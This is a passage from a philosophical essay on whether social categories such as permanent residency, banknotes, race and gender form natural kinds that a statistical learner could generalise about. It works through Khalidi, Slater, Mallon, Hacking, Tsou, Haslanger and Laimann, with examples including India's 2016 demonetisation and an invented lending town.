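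The mechanism is the most criticized part of Boyd's account. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2014) describes the thermostat in his guest room. It is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism, but it keeps the temperature steady only while it has power, and he switches the heat off when he has no guests. If the wiring is bad and the thermostat merely happens not to fail during a visit, the thermostat alone doesn't explain why the guests were warm. He could build a robot to switch it back on, but then he would have to ask what keeps the robot working. The learner needs the properties to stay together, and a mechanism ensures that only if something keeps the mechanism working.

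Slater argues that a mechanism is not necessary either. Biologists at first thought two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, were physically identical. The two species don't interbreed, so interbreeding can't keep them similar. They have a common ancestor, and not much has happened since to drive them apart. Slater thinks it odd to call an absence of disturbance a mechanism. He also discusses the philosopher Carl Craver's worry that Boyd relies on kinds of mechanism but doesn't explain when two mechanisms are of the same kind. The worry also applies to institutions. Canada and Australia both have officials who vet applicants for permanent residence, and it isn't obvious whether these are one kind of mechanism or two.

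Slater therefore drops the mechanism and keeps the stability. He imagines five friends, Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim, who go about together. Someone who sees the first three at the mall can expect the other two, whatever it is that keeps them friends and however long they stay. To state this exactly, take a kind φ with the properties P, Q, R, S and T, and call any few of them a sub-cluster. Write [φ]x for "x has a good many of these properties". The cluster is *cliquishly stable* when, for every x and for many sub-clusters φ₁, φ₂ and so on,

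p □→ (([φ₁]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ ([φ₂]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ …)

The arrow "⇒" means "makes it probable that", and "p □→" means "if p had been the case, it would still have been true that". The formula means that a few of the properties make the rest probable, and would have done so even if other things had been different. The supposition p must not contradict the laws of nature or the pattern itself, and must matter to the field in question.

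That last condition matters, as an example Slater borrows from the philosopher Marc Lange shows. Lange reports a belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American heritage have blood of type O or type A. If so, it is an accident of who crossed from Siberia, and a slightly warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have changed it. An emergency doctor can still rely on it, because she wants to know what would have happened if she had given the blood sooner, and prehistoric weather is irrelevant to that question.

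Khalidi, in his 2023 book, agrees that Boyd asked for too much. An electron has no internal mechanism. Male and female animals differ in similar ways across many species, though chromosomes mainly determine sex in humans and temperature often determines it in reptiles. But Khalidi keeps causation in his account. For him a natural kind is a node in a causal network, meaning one or a few properties from which many others follow in a recurring pattern. The isotope lithium-7 has atomic number 3 and mass number 7, and its density, melting point and conductivity follow from those. Boyd's mechanisms are then one of several ways that causes can tie properties together. Khalidi objects that accounts like Slater's leave the stability of clusters unexplained, and he cites an argument that clustering may be enough for prediction but not for explanation.

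### Khalidi's two questions

To find out which social kinds could be nodes, Khalidi asks two things about each. Does the kind exist only if people have attitudes towards it? And is something an instance of the kind only if people have attitudes towards that very thing? By an attitude he means a belief or other mental state that represents the kind, and not a feeling for or against it. He sets out the answers in a table, which comes to this:

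| Examples | Does the kind depend on attitudes towards it? | Does each instance depend on attitudes towards it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, racism | No | No |
| Money, war | Yes | No |
| Permanent resident, prime minister | Yes | Yes |

The disagreement with Searle over recessions and wars concerned the upper rows. The bottom row contains offices and legal statuses. Khalidi considers whether Pericles was a prime minister before anyone had thought of the post, since Plutarch says he held first place among Athenian statesmen for forty years. Khalidi answers that calling Pericles a prime minister is a figure of speech, because Athens had no such office and nobody had appointed him to it.

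Khalidi doesn't insist that each kind stays in one row. *Permanent resident* in ancient Athens may have started in the same row as money and moved down when the status was written into law, and he thinks some kinds have a more conventional and a less conventional version. He also conjectures that the bottom row contains the most purely conventional kinds. His argument that these aren't natural kinds rests on that conjecture, not on the answers in the table.

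### Minds are not the obstacle

Everything in the table depends on minds somehow. Many philosophers would therefore not count any of it as real, because they define the real as whatever exists independently of minds. The definition is meant to exclude unicorns, but Khalidi objects that it also excludes polyethylene, which chemists made, and dogs and canola, which breeders made. None of these would exist without minds.

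A defender of the definition can say that minds merely caused polyethylene to exist but constitute unicorns, because a unicorn is nothing more than what people imagine. Khalidi replies that minds also constitute beliefs, pains and depressions, and few people would class depression with unicorns. Excluding only things that could not possibly have existed without minds has the same problem, because it rules out psychological kinds as well as fictional ones. He compares mind with life. Tigers and larvae could not exist in a lifeless universe, but nobody thinks this makes them less real.

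This shows that a kind can depend on minds and still be real, but not that any particular social kind is real. To separate *recession* from *permanent resident*, Khalidi therefore looks at the links between each kind's properties.

### A hundred metres underwater

Suppose a legislature required permanent residents to be able to swim 100 metres underwater. Every permanent resident in the jurisdiction would then have this ability. The ability is a real causal property of a human body, but it would accompany the status only because the legislators had decided so, and they could as easily have chosen juggling. The melting point of lithium-7, by contrast, follows from the make-up of the atom. Khalidi calls the link between residence and swimming conventional, and such links are his reason for denying that the status, as it stands, is a natural kind. He remarks that no sociologist would win a grant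 to study the connection, though it might be interesting to ask why the legislators wanted it.

Khalidi allows two ways in which the properties of a category made by rules could still be causally linked. The first is that people may have written the rules down after the pattern already existed. Athens formalised the status of its resident foreigners, the metics, in the constitution of Cleisthenes in 508/7 BCE. Khalidi thinks metics were probably already trading, serving in the army, staying out of politics and going without land. One could object that they owned no land only because others, perhaps out of prejudice, would not sell it to them. Khalidi answers that many causal properties depend on surroundings in this way, including an animal's fitness, which can vanish when its environment changes. He says the links between the metics' properties became conventional once the Athenians had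 codified the pattern, though remnants of the causes may have persisted.

A rule can also cause clustering, because the people who hold a status may come to share properties that nobody legislated, such as living in cities.

### What the examiners do

The following objection is not Khalidi's. A law about swimming has no effect on who becomes a resident until somebody applies it. In an invented example, 2 per cent of 100,000 applicants can make the swim. The examiners pass all 2,000 of them and, by mistake, one in every thousand non-swimmers, which adds 98. Of the 2,098 people who become permanent residents, 95 per cent can swim 100 metres underwater, compared with 2 per cent of the general population. A statistical learner with access to the records would find this association quickly, but could not tell from the numbers that it was conventional. If the examiners were more careless and passed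 one in every hundred non-swimmers, 980 would get through, and 67 per cent of the residents would be swimmers.

The strength of the link between being a permanent resident and being able to swim therefore depends on how well the examiners do their job, which is an ordinary causal matter. Khalidi's own account implies this, because if an official's mistaken decision usually stands, a non-swimmer approved by mistake is a permanent resident who can't swim. Someone has to enforce the rule, so it doesn't guarantee the property in the way that having a mass of one kilogram guarantees having a mass of less than two.

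Boyd's principle supports the same conclusion. If social practices change the world only through ordinary causes, then any correlation a rule has left in the data must have come about through somebody's actions. The examiners look like a homeostatic mechanism, and an examiner who turns an applicant away is uncontroversially a cause. Some of Boyd's own examples are more disputed. He counts shared selective pressures among the mechanisms that keep a species uniform, but Slater points out that philosophers of biology disagree about whether natural selection is a cause at all or only a statistical property of populations.

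Khalidi could reply that the examiners' test means swimming helps to bring about residence, but nothing further happens to people because they are residents who can swim, and a node in a causal network needs effects of its own. His 2023 book does allow kinds with very few properties. Mill thought a real kind should have an inexhaustible stock of properties, while the American philosopher C. S. Peirce required only two, and Khalidi agrees with Peirce provided that one of the two causes the other. By that standard, the law has given being a good swimmer a new effect, but not being a permanent resident.

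The reply is fair, and Slater's condition leads to a similar verdict for a different reason. Suppose the country has 40 million citizens, of whom 800,000 can make the swim. Someone who knows that a woman is a permanent resident can be fairly sure that she is a strong swimmer, but learning that a woman is a strong swimmer gives almost no information about her status, because only about one strong swimmer in 400 is a permanent resident. Similarly, Peg and Tim are not much of a clique if Peg never goes to the mall without Tim but Tim is there every day whether or not she is.

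An entry rule by itself gives a learner a real correlation but a cluster with few properties. What happens to people after they get the status could add more. Employers hire them without asking for a visa, registrars accept their documents, and a bank may lend to them where it would refuse a visitor. These are effects of the status, and each also depends on somebody who checks a card and acts on it.

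### Repealing the rule

While a rule stays in force, the data may not show whether people could end a link by voting to change the rule. The test is to change the rule, hold everything else as constant as possible, and see which properties the members keep.

If the legislature drops the swimming requirement, and officials admit another 2,098 people the following year without regard to swimming, only about 42 of them can make the swim. The share of strong swimmers among all permanent residents then falls from 95 to 49 per cent in a year. It stays well above the newcomers' 2 per cent because the earlier residents can still swim. An entry rule filters people only once, but its effects last for as long as the people admitted under it remain.

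Ending the swimming requirement would presumably not change permanent residents' tendency to live in cities, but abolishing the status of permanent resident altogether might. If immigrants settle in cities because their relatives and jobs are there, they would continue to do so without the status. The pattern would then belong to immigrants in general, and the legal status would only mark some of them. Khalidi's Canadian figure for immigrants is consistent with this explanation. If permanent residents instead live in cities because the status lets them take city jobs closed to people on temporary visas, the pattern would fade if the status were abolished. Only in that case has the status itself entered into a new causal pattern, as Khalidi's second way back requires.

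Recession is at the other end. If a government removed the word from every statute and statistical manual, output and employment would still fall together in the next slump. Metics are probably somewhere in between. If the Athenians had repealed the law on metics, neighbours who disliked selling land to foreigners might well have kept refusing, and such refusals would be the remnants that Khalidi mentions.

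This does not separate causal links from conventional ones as cleanly as Khalidi would like. Slater's thermostat stops affecting the temperature when he turns it off, but it did affect the temperature while it was on. Likewise, a law can be a cause even though its effects end when it is repealed. The swimming requirement is different from a natural link because legislators could end it for any reason, whereas nobody can decide that lithium-7 should melt at a different temperature. That part of the distinction seems right, and it is the part that matters for a learner.

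### The 500-rupee note

India came close to running this test on money. On 8 November 2016 the government announced that its existing 500 and 1,000 rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. According to the finance ministry's *Economic Survey 2016–17*, they made up 86 per cent of the cash in circulation. The ministry let people keep using the notes for a few days, a period it later extended, at government hospitals, railway and bus ticket counters, state-authorised milk booths, public-sector petrol stations and crematoria. People could deposit them in a bank until 30 December. An Act of 2017 ended the Reserve Bank of India's liability for the notes and made it an offence to hold more than ten of them, or more than 25 for study or collecting.

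The properties of a 500-rupee note did not all go at once. They went separately, and each went when the thing that had been supporting it went:

| Property of the note | What happened to it | What it had rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Size, paper, portrait of Gandhi | Unchanged | The printing |
| Legal tender for any debt | Ended at midnight | The government's rule |
| Buys a railway ticket | Ended when the exemption ran out | An exception to the new rule |
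| A bank will take it on deposit | Ended after 30 December | A deadline in the new rule |
| A stranger will take it for goods | Went as people heard the news | What people expected others to accept |

A system trained on every cash purchase in India up to 8 November 2016 would have found an almost perfect association between the look of the 500 and 1,000 rupee notes and what they could buy. This association would have been more reliable than most of what biologists know about species. By the next morning it no longer held, because the government had withdrawn the notes, and nothing in the recent data would have predicted the change. A longer record would have helped, since India had also withdrawn high-value notes in 1946 and 1978. A learner can pick up the possibility that a rule will be repealed if its data go back far enough or cover enough countries.

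The last row of the table is consistent with Boyd's principle that a classification cannot change causal powers directly, without a causal process. The decree changed the notes' legal status everywhere in India at the same instant, in villages with no radio as much as in Delhi, which looks like an exception. But it changed the notes' causal powers only as the news spread through newspapers, televisions and gossip. A shopkeeper who had not heard the announcement would still have taken the note the next day, and his customer would have left with the rice.

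Khalidi writes that money would cease to exist in a community if its members suddenly refused every token and turned to barter, even if the coins and notes were still around. In India in 2016, only two denominations stopped being money. The 100-rupee note kept the same sort of legal backing as before, and people went on using it because they still needed something that everyone would accept. A government can give or take away legal tender status overnight. It is harder to stop people from generally accepting something as payment, and a government that tried would probably find its citizens trading in something else. This fits Khalidi's suggestion that one social kind can have a more conventional version and a less conventional one.

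Even the withdrawn notes remained predictable for a while. In its annual report for 2017–18, the Reserve Bank stated that people had returned notes worth 15.31 trillion rupees, or 99.3 per cent of the 15.42 trillion in circulation on the day of the announcement. People took their notes to the one place where they could still get something for them. A learner could have predicted most of this from the new rules and some idea of what people want, but not just from how people had used the notes in October.

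India's demonetisation is a flawed test because the government also limited cash withdrawals and introduced new 500- and 2,000-rupee notes within days, so the effects on trade can't show what the loss of legal status did by itself. The new 500-rupee note had the same value and name as the old one but a different design. A learner that had tied its concept to the design would have been wrong to distrust the new notes, though right to distrust the old ones.

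### Natural for a cashier

In *Epistemic categories and causal kinds*, a review of Khalidi's 2013 book, Magnus argues that "K is a natural kind" is an incomplete claim until one adds a domain, as in "K is a natural kind for fluid dynamics". Khalidi also ties kinds to domains but leaves the domain out of his definition, so one can read his slogan about nodes with or without it. On Magnus's view, there is little left to dispute about whether the old 500-rupee note was ever a natural kind, because the answer can differ between domains. For a cashier in 2015, the note was as good a kind as blood type is for Lange's doctor, because the suppositions that mattered at the till didn't include a decree cancelling the note at midnight. For an economic historian comparing currencies over a century, the notes of one series are about as uninteresting a kind as things that weigh one kilogram.

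Magnus also doubts that Khalidi's two descriptions of natural kinds, as categories that support successful science and as nodes in causal networks, answer the same question. Khalidi uses the first as a guide to the second. Rule-made categories give this doubt some support, since the category of swimming residents is useful for prediction but fits the description of a causal node poorly.

Ingo Brigandt goes further in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about ‘natural kinds’*. He thinks Boyd, Slater and Khalidi each describe some kinds correctly but not all, and he recommends asking what people want each kind for. He quotes David Ludwig, who argues that once we know a kind is, say, a node in a causal network and not a homeostatic cluster, we learn nothing more by asking whether it is natural. This is persuasive for *permanent resident*. If we knew which of its properties the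 examiners maintain, which come from employers and banks, and which immigrants would have anyway, calling it a natural kind would add very little.

A learner needs a record of what each link between properties depends on. Brigandt makes this point against Slater. Slater's account looks like the most general of the three, because Boyd's clusters and Khalidi's networks are also stable clusters, but it leaves out the causal relations that some kinds must have if they are to explain anything. A system that helps cashiers can rely on stability alone for years, but one that advises a finance ministry can't, because the ministry will ask what happens if it changes a rule, and the next change may be to a different rule. In May 2023 the Reserve Bank of India withdrew the 2,000-rupee note that it had introduced after the 2016 announcement. This time it asked people to return the notes to banks but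 left them legal tender.

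## What keeps categories of people stable

Unlike banknotes, people usually know how others classify them, and many change what they do as a result. Categories such as *widow*, *black* or *schizophrenic* might therefore be harder to generalize about than *500-rupee note*, yet social scientists constantly generalize about some of them. Race correlates with health, schooling, employment and wealth, although most social scientists no longer believe that races differ deeply in biology. Mallon and Kelly (2012), in *Making Race Out of Nothing*, ask how a category with no biological basis can be so useful. They quote the philosopher Michael Root, who compares race with marital status, another product of convention that predicts health.

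### The Harbour families

Mallon uses social roles to explain such findings in *The Construction of Human Kinds* (2016). By his and Kelly's definition, a community has a social role for a type of person when three conditions hold. People have a label for the type or a mental picture of it, with beliefs and evaluations attached. Most of them share these beliefs and know that they share them, so the beliefs are common knowledge. Many of the beliefs also guide action, because they specify how such people should behave or how others should treat them.

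An invented town illustrates how a role can produce the facts people believe about it. Some of the town's families descend from fishermen at the harbour and others from farmers on the hill.

1. The townspeople believe that Harbour families do not repay loans.
2. This becomes common knowledge. Each lender knows that the other lenders believe it, and the Harbour families know it too.
3. Lenders charge Hill families 10 per cent interest and Harbour families 40 per cent.
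4. Harbour borrowers adjust. Some cannot keep up the payments, and others see little point in protecting a good name that nobody will give them. One in four defaults, compared with one in twenty on the hill.
5. The lenders check their ledgers, see that Harbour families do repay less often, and go on charging them 40 per cent.

Suppose the families are otherwise alike, so that Harbour borrowers who paid 10 per cent would also default only one time in twenty. A lender is unlikely to find this out. For every £100 he lends, he gets back 0.75 × £140 = £105 from Harbour families and 0.95 × £110 = £104.50 from families on the hill, so the two groups are about equally profitable. If he believes that a quarter of Harbour families default whatever the rate, he expects to get back only 0.75 × £110 = £82.50 for every £100 he lends them at 10 per cent, so he never tries it. He correctly predicts how often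 Harbour borrowers default at 40 per cent, but doesn't realise that the higher rate causes the extra defaults.

The second step matters because if only one lender held the belief, Harbour families could borrow from the others. On the fourth step, Laimann (2018) reports in *Capricious Kinds* that Mallon distinguishes three ways in which a classification can change the people it applies to. They may change on purpose, because the label shows them a new way to act or makes some actions more rewarding. They may change without deciding to. Or other people may change the surroundings of those classified, as happened with residential segregation in the United States.

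Mallon then uses Boyd's idea of homeostatic clusters. In his account, the social role is the mechanism that keeps the properties of Harbour people together, so a learner can infer some of those properties from others. He claims only to show how this could happen, and leaves it to research to determine whether a particular role does hold such a cluster together.

### What the psychology supports

Mallon and Kelly think social scientists have neglected the psychology in this loop. Their evidence mainly concerns the first step (the shared belief) and the third (the treatment).

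Some researchers trace part of the shared belief in categories of people to essentialism, the assumption that members of a kind inherit an inner nature that explains how they behave. The psychologists Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found that four-year-olds expected a baby cow raised by pigs to grow up to say "moo". That experiment was about animals, but other researchers have found similar patterns in how people in several cultures think about race and ethnicity. Many of these researchers don't believe in biological races, so they suspect that the patterns come from an innate mechanism that evolved for some other purpose.

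If they are right, the parts of racial thinking that come from essentialism should vary little between societies, and the parts it does not guide should vary a lot. Mixed parentage is a good test because species seldom interbreed, so a habit suited to species gives little guidance on it. Mallon and the anthropologist Doug Jones each predicted that rules for classifying people of mixed parentage would vary more than rules for everyone else, and Jones has argued that they do. The historian George Fredrickson describes how an elaborate scheme of *castas* in colonial Latin America collapsed into three loose categories because intermarriage had created too many types to keep track of.

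Essentialism can also reinforce the loop without further prejudice. Parents pass on wealth to the same children who, on the common view, inherit their race. White Americans had ten times the wealth of black Americans in 2007, according to Federal Reserve figures that Mallon and Kelly cite. The effects of past oppression of women do not accumulate in the same way, because men and women have the same proportion of women among their ancestors.

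For the third step, Mallon and Kelly rely on an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names drew roughly 50 per cent more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Better qualifications raised callbacks by 30 per cent for résumés with white-sounding names but brought no similar gain for those with black-sounding names. This also bears on the fourth step, since people have less reason to acquire qualifications that employers ignore.

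Mallon and Kelly attribute the employers' choices to implicit bias, meaning automatic associations that a person may not know she has and may sincerely reject. They admit that this takes some speculation, and later evidence makes it look weaker. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) pooled 492 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* and found that changes in people's scores on tests of implicit bias did not bring about changes in their behaviour. The loop doesn't depend on this explanation, however, because it only needs employers to treat applicants differently, and the experiment shows that they did.

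The evidence that people adjust is thinner. According to one well-known theory, black American students do worse at school because their peers disparage studying as "acting white". Researchers in North Carolina found no difference between black and white students' attitudes to school, while Roland Fryer and Paul Torelli found that in some districts the black students with the highest grades were less popular, which was not true of white students. Wiegman and Mallon, in *Applied Philosophy of Social Science*, call the evidence mixed. They also describe Joel Ruiz and Achmed Valdés, close friends in Cuba who both emigrated to Florida. People there saw Ruiz as black and Valdés as white, and the two grew apart. Ruiz took a job in a black-owned bar, went to an African-American barber and generally avoided white neighbourhoods. This is only one case, but it is useful because it compares the same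 two men in different societies.

### Moving targets

Hacking, to whom Boyd was replying, drew the opposite lesson from such feedback. He called a kind "interactive" when classifying its members changes them so much that the classifiers have to revise the category. In his example of schizophrenia, as Laimann recounts it, doctors revised the diagnosis twice. The doctors who introduced it considered hearing voices a minor symptom, so patients had no reason to hide it and many reported it. About thirty years later, doctors made it a main criterion. People then came to want to avoid the diagnosis, so patients stopped reporting voices, and doctors gave the symptom less weight again. Allen (2018) notes in *Kinds behaving badly* that for Hacking the feedback can also run through other people, for instance when a diagnosis leads officials to set up special schools, so patients need not know about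 the label.

Hacking called the objects of the human sciences moving targets. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, reads him as inferring that these categories cannot support reliable predictions, and that this separates the human sciences from the natural ones. Khalidi and Rachel Cooper objected that feedback between a classification and the things it classifies isn't peculiar to people. Breeders who classified some wolves as tame and bred from them ended up with dogs, and had to revise their classification too.

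Mallon argues that we can know about categories of people if our theories improve faster than the people change, just as biologists can know about species because they learn much faster than species evolve. He expects that our theories often will, because feedback that stabilises a role tends to be more common and more powerful than feedback that disrupts it. As with the lenders' ledgers, people who expect a certain behaviour tend to act in ways that produce it.

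Mallon proposes two further sources of stability. The first is that a way of classifying people may be in equilibrium with the behaviour it produces, much as the first-occupant rule is in equilibrium with the way people use fields. He and Kelly concede that this becomes less plausible over longer times and greater cultural distances. In those cases they rely on the second source, essentialism, which they think persists even when beliefs about particular groups change.

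Hiring offers some evidence for Mallon's view. *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring over time* (Quillian, Pager, Hexel and colleagues, 2017) pooled American experiments conducted since 1989. White applicants received on average 36 per cent more callbacks than black applicants, and the gap did not shrink in 25 years. This suggests that one kind of treatment has been stable in one country. It does not show that stabilising feedback is generally stronger than destabilising feedback, and neither Mallon nor anyone else has a common scale for comparing how fast people change with how fast theories improve.

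Mallon's argument also assumes that the learner continues to learn. Scientists can revise their theory of schizophrenia when patients stop reporting voices. A model that learns nothing after training can't adjust, however slowly people change, so its categories stay accurate only if the roles stay the same.

### Hysteria and phenylketonuria

In an earlier paper, *Social Construction, HPC Kinds, and the Projectability of Human Categories*, Tsou grants that social roles support predictions but denies that the predictions last. He calls a projection "transitory" if it holds only while certain social arrangements continue, and "robust" if it would still hold across a wide range of changes in those arrangements. For example, it more or less follows from what a teacher is that teachers have had an education. The finding that teachers are less likely than other people to go to prison is a real discovery,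 but a transitory one, because the arrangements behind it could change.

Tsou's clearest robust case is phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder in which the liver lacks an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a component of protein in food. If an infant with PKU eats an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the developing brain. On a diet low in phenylalanine, the brain develops normally. Tsou makes a similar claim about schizophrenia, where drugs that reduce dopamine activity relieve psychosis, and about bipolar disorder, which has unclear biological causes but is treated with lithium.

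Tsou contrasts this with hysteria. Recorded cases rose dramatically in France in the 1880s. The neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot presented hysterical patients to audiences at the Salpêtrière hospital, painters and photographers depicted them, and doctors, patients and the public all knew how a hysteric behaved. Every condition for a social role was in place. Yet the diagnosis declined through the twentieth century and had virtually disappeared by the 1980s, after psychiatrists divided it into several others. Tsou concludes that a category of people supports robust projections only if it at least partly picks out a biological kind whose members share some internal mechanism.

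Predictions about PKU have changed even though its biology has not. In 1950 the prediction that mattered most to a parent was that a baby with PKU would grow up severely disabled. Hospitals began to screen newborns in the 1960s, and the prediction stopped being true wherever doctors prescribed the diet in time. It is still true that an infant with PKU will suffer brain damage if fed an ordinary diet. But a conditional statement is also true of the Harbour families, since a quarter of them default when lenders charge 40 per cent. Tsou could answer that the statement about PKU holds in every society, while the one about loans probably depends on wages, the law on debt and much else. That difference is real, but Tsou himself says it is one of degree.

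Tsou also considers the Indian caste system, which the philosopher Stephen Turner suggested to him as a counterexample. The inference that members of higher castes tend to be wealthier has held for a long time. Tsou replies that it has held because people enforced rules and discriminated in employment, and that it would fail if they stopped. He is probably right, but an inference that depends on such practices can still hold for centuries. For predictions over the next ten years, caste may be nearly as dependable as PKU. Hysteria shows that one well-known role could vanish within a century, but one case doesn't establish that purely social roles generally do.

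Mallon can reply that he set out to show that categories made by people can have real and systematic effects, and Tsou concedes that transitory projections may be enough for that. Mallon can also reply that he doesn't insist that the properties in a cluster are all social. He leaves it to investigation what holds each cluster together, and allows for "partial construction", in which natural properties and a social role both contribute. Tsou thinks Mallon cannot stay neutral about this if he wants to explain projections that last.

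Mallon's work with Kelly offers a better reply to Tsou. Tsou looks for a slow-changing biological mechanism in a category's members, but there may be one in the people who classify them. If essentialism is part of human psychology, it will change about as slowly as liver enzymes do. It would support only a few projections, such as that people will keep treating certain groups as having an inherited nature and will assign children to their parents' group. It would not determine which groups people treat this way, or how many job callbacks members of those groups get.

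### Parents' evening

Both sides so far assume that we know which category is in question. The philosopher Sally Haslanger has argued that we may be mistaken about our own categories. Her argument depends on the meaning of "socially constructed", a phrase that applies to both ideas and things. Mallon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008), uses Ptolemy's theory that the universe revolves around the earth as its example of a constructed idea. Ptolemy helped to construct the theory without constructing a universe that fits it.

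A thing may be socially constructed in two ways. People may cause it to exist or to have its typical features, as lenders cause the high rate of default. Or they may constitute it through their rules, as with United States senators and licensed dogs. Everyone knows that senators are socially constructed, so the interesting claims concern what Mallon calls covert constructions, which people take to be natural.

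Haslanger makes this claim about gender and race in *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?* (2000). She proposed that someone is a woman if and only if others systematically subordinate her in some respect, such as economically or legally, and single her out for this by real or imagined bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Men are those whom others privilege because of features they take as evidence of a male's role. Similarly, a group is a race if others subordinate or privilege its members and mark them out by bodily features that they take as evidence of ancestry in a particular region. On this definition, a man's race can depend on where he lives, as the story of Ruiz and Valdés suggests.

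Under Haslanger's definitions, there would be females but no women if subordination ended, and she accepts this. The philosopher Katharine Jenkins has objected that the definition of women excludes trans women whom others do not perceive as female. Haslanger offered it as a tool for criticising injustice, and did not claim that it captured what people ordinarily mean by the word. The definition also affects what a learner can discover. A learner who defines women biologically can find out that they tend to earn less, but under Haslanger's definition it is true by definition that women are subordinate in some respect, just as Khalidi's one-kilogram pineapple must weigh less than two kilograms.

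She also distinguishes the *manifest* concept, which people take themselves to be applying, from the *operative* concept, which best fits what they do. *What Are We Talking About?* (2005) illustrates this with American schools that send letters to "parents" and invite "parents" to meetings. Asked what a parent is, people may describe a mother or father by birth, so the manifest concept is progenitor. But the schools expect whoever looks after the child, who may be a step-parent, a grandmother or an older brother, so the operative concept is caregiver.

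A learner that had only the school's records of who came to meetings and who signed the reports would form the concept *caregiver*, which is the right concept for sending out next month's invitations. But if the head teacher asked it for the parents of every child because a clinic needed to trace an inherited disease, it would wrongly list the grandmothers who had come to meetings or signed reports. A learner that had taken the meaning of *parent* from a dictionary would make the opposite mistake and leave those grandmothers off the invitations.

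With race the same gap is harder to notice. The applicants in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment existed only on paper, so they had no ancestry. A model trained on the callbacks would still find a category that predicted the employers' decisions well, but it would have learned only how employers treat a certain sort of name. If a doctor who believed that race was a guide to genes then asked the model which patients were black, she would mean a genetic category, while the model would be using one based on employers' reactions to names.

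Some philosophers would use a causal theory of reference to deny that there is any mismatch, but the theory would not help the doctor even if it were correct. On this theory, a word can refer to something its users are badly mistaken about, as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry. In a passage quoted in Root's review of *The Construction of Human Kinds*, Mallon suggests that as ideas about race came to have effects, racial words shifted to refer to the social kinds that the use of those words had created. The doctor would then mean the social kind without knowing it. In *Social Construction and Achieving Reference*, Mallon (2017) acknowledges that it is not clear that a word can refer to a constructed kind if its users firmly take the kind to be natural. The doctor asked her question to learn about genes, so an answer about social position would mislead her whatever the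 word refers to.

### Two layers

Haslanger's definitions include only the social position. Laimann thinks that many categories of people have two layers, a base kind and a status. The base is whatever properties officially define the category, such as being female. The status is the set of expectations, constraints and opportunities that people acquire when others recognise them as members. Someone can have the status without the base if others wrongly believe they are a member. The base need not be biological. Being unemployed officially means having no paid work and being available for it, and the status includes stigma. Researchers who studied the poor health of unemployed people looked mostly at lack of money and of a daily routine, and have only recently found evidence that the stigma itself does harm.

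She argues that Hacking and his critics are wrong to concentrate on instability. In some strains, a single bacterium can grow within thirty hours into a population in which every base pair of the genome has mutated thirty times, yet microbiologists still manage to study them. Slow change can even be a hindrance, since people might have discovered evolution sooner if horses had reproduced as fast as bacteria. Scientists need to understand what causes change and what causes stability.

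On this view, stabilising feedback, which Mallon counts in favour of his categories, can be worse than disruptive feedback. Doctors at least find out that something is wrong with a diagnosis when patients stop fitting it, but when women conform to what people expect of them, the expectation looks like knowledge. Scientists who looked for the causes of differences between men and women in brains and hormones used a category that predicted well, and this success hid the effects of upbringing and restricted opportunities. The lenders are in the same position, because their records confirm their belief every year.

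Laimann doubts that studying the status as well as the base will always be possible. The status of a woman varies with her class, race and country, and a label can push the same person in opposite directions. A criminal conviction may make a man resolve to obey the law, but it may also push him back toward crime by stopping employers from hiring him. Statuses also change for reasons that nobody can test. Historians can discuss why the Stonewall riots of 1969 in New York led to a gay liberation movement, but they can't observe what would have happened without the riots.

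Mallon could accept much of this. His theory is about the status, and Laimann uses his list of causal routes to show how complicated the status is. She recommends only caution, since she accepts that some statuses are understood well enough to support predictions. She and Mallon disagree about how often this is true and whether a successful prediction should reassure anyone.

### The next ten years

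Suppose a bank trains a model on ten years of the town's ledgers and uses it for the next ten. The model predicts that a quarter of Harbour borrowers will default.

If Mallon is right about how strong stabilising feedback is, the prediction will probably hold, because the beliefs and interest rates that produced the old figures will produce similar ones again. For the same reason, a model trained on American callbacks from the 1990s would have predicted callbacks well in the 2000s. Hacking would expect predictions to fail sooner, particularly where a label is prominent and people care about it. For example, a model trained on one decade's psychiatric records might count the absence of reported voices as evidence against schizophrenia after patients had learned not to mention them.

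Tsou's distinction implies that some of a model's predictions will stay accurate longer than others. A diagnosis should continue to predict a drug's effect, but it might stop predicting a patient's chance of holding a job. Over ten years, though, Tsou and Mallon may expect much the same of a deeply entrenched role, because a transitory projection can still hold throughout a given decade.

If lenders began to treat the two groups alike, the category the model had learned from their behaviour would no longer help predict it. Townspeople would still call the same families "Harbour", so the professed category would outlast the practised one. Under Haslanger's distinction, a model can therefore go out of date even if people define their words as before.

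Laimann's argument affects what we can infer from the model's success. Suppose that in the second decade a court orders lenders to charge everyone 10 per cent. Harbour defaults fall to one in twenty, but the model still predicts one in four. If there is no court order and the bank uses the model to set interest rates, the model will recommend 40 per cent and a quarter of the harbour borrowers will default. The model will be accurate, but it will have helped to cause the defaults it predicted.

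Adding the interest rate to the training data would not let a learner separate the effect of the family from the effect of the rate, because in the old ledgers every Harbour family paid 40 per cent and every Hill family paid 10. Separating them would require lending to a hundred Harbour families at 10 per cent and counting the defaults. About 25 defaults would mean that the lenders were also right about the cause, while about five would mean that the rate was responsible. A lender who shares the town's opinion expects to lose £17.50 on every £100 lent this way, which helps explain why the ledgers contain no such loans.

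## Why unrelated societies have similar institutions

A bank that has studied ten years of Harbour loans knows something about lending in that town, but may know nothing about lending in a port on the other side of the world. Yet economists write about money in general and anthropologists about marriage in general, even though some of the societies they study never had contact with one another. A learner trained on one of those societies could make predictions about the others that come true by more than luck only if their institutions are similar for a reason and not by accident.

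### Copies of a common model

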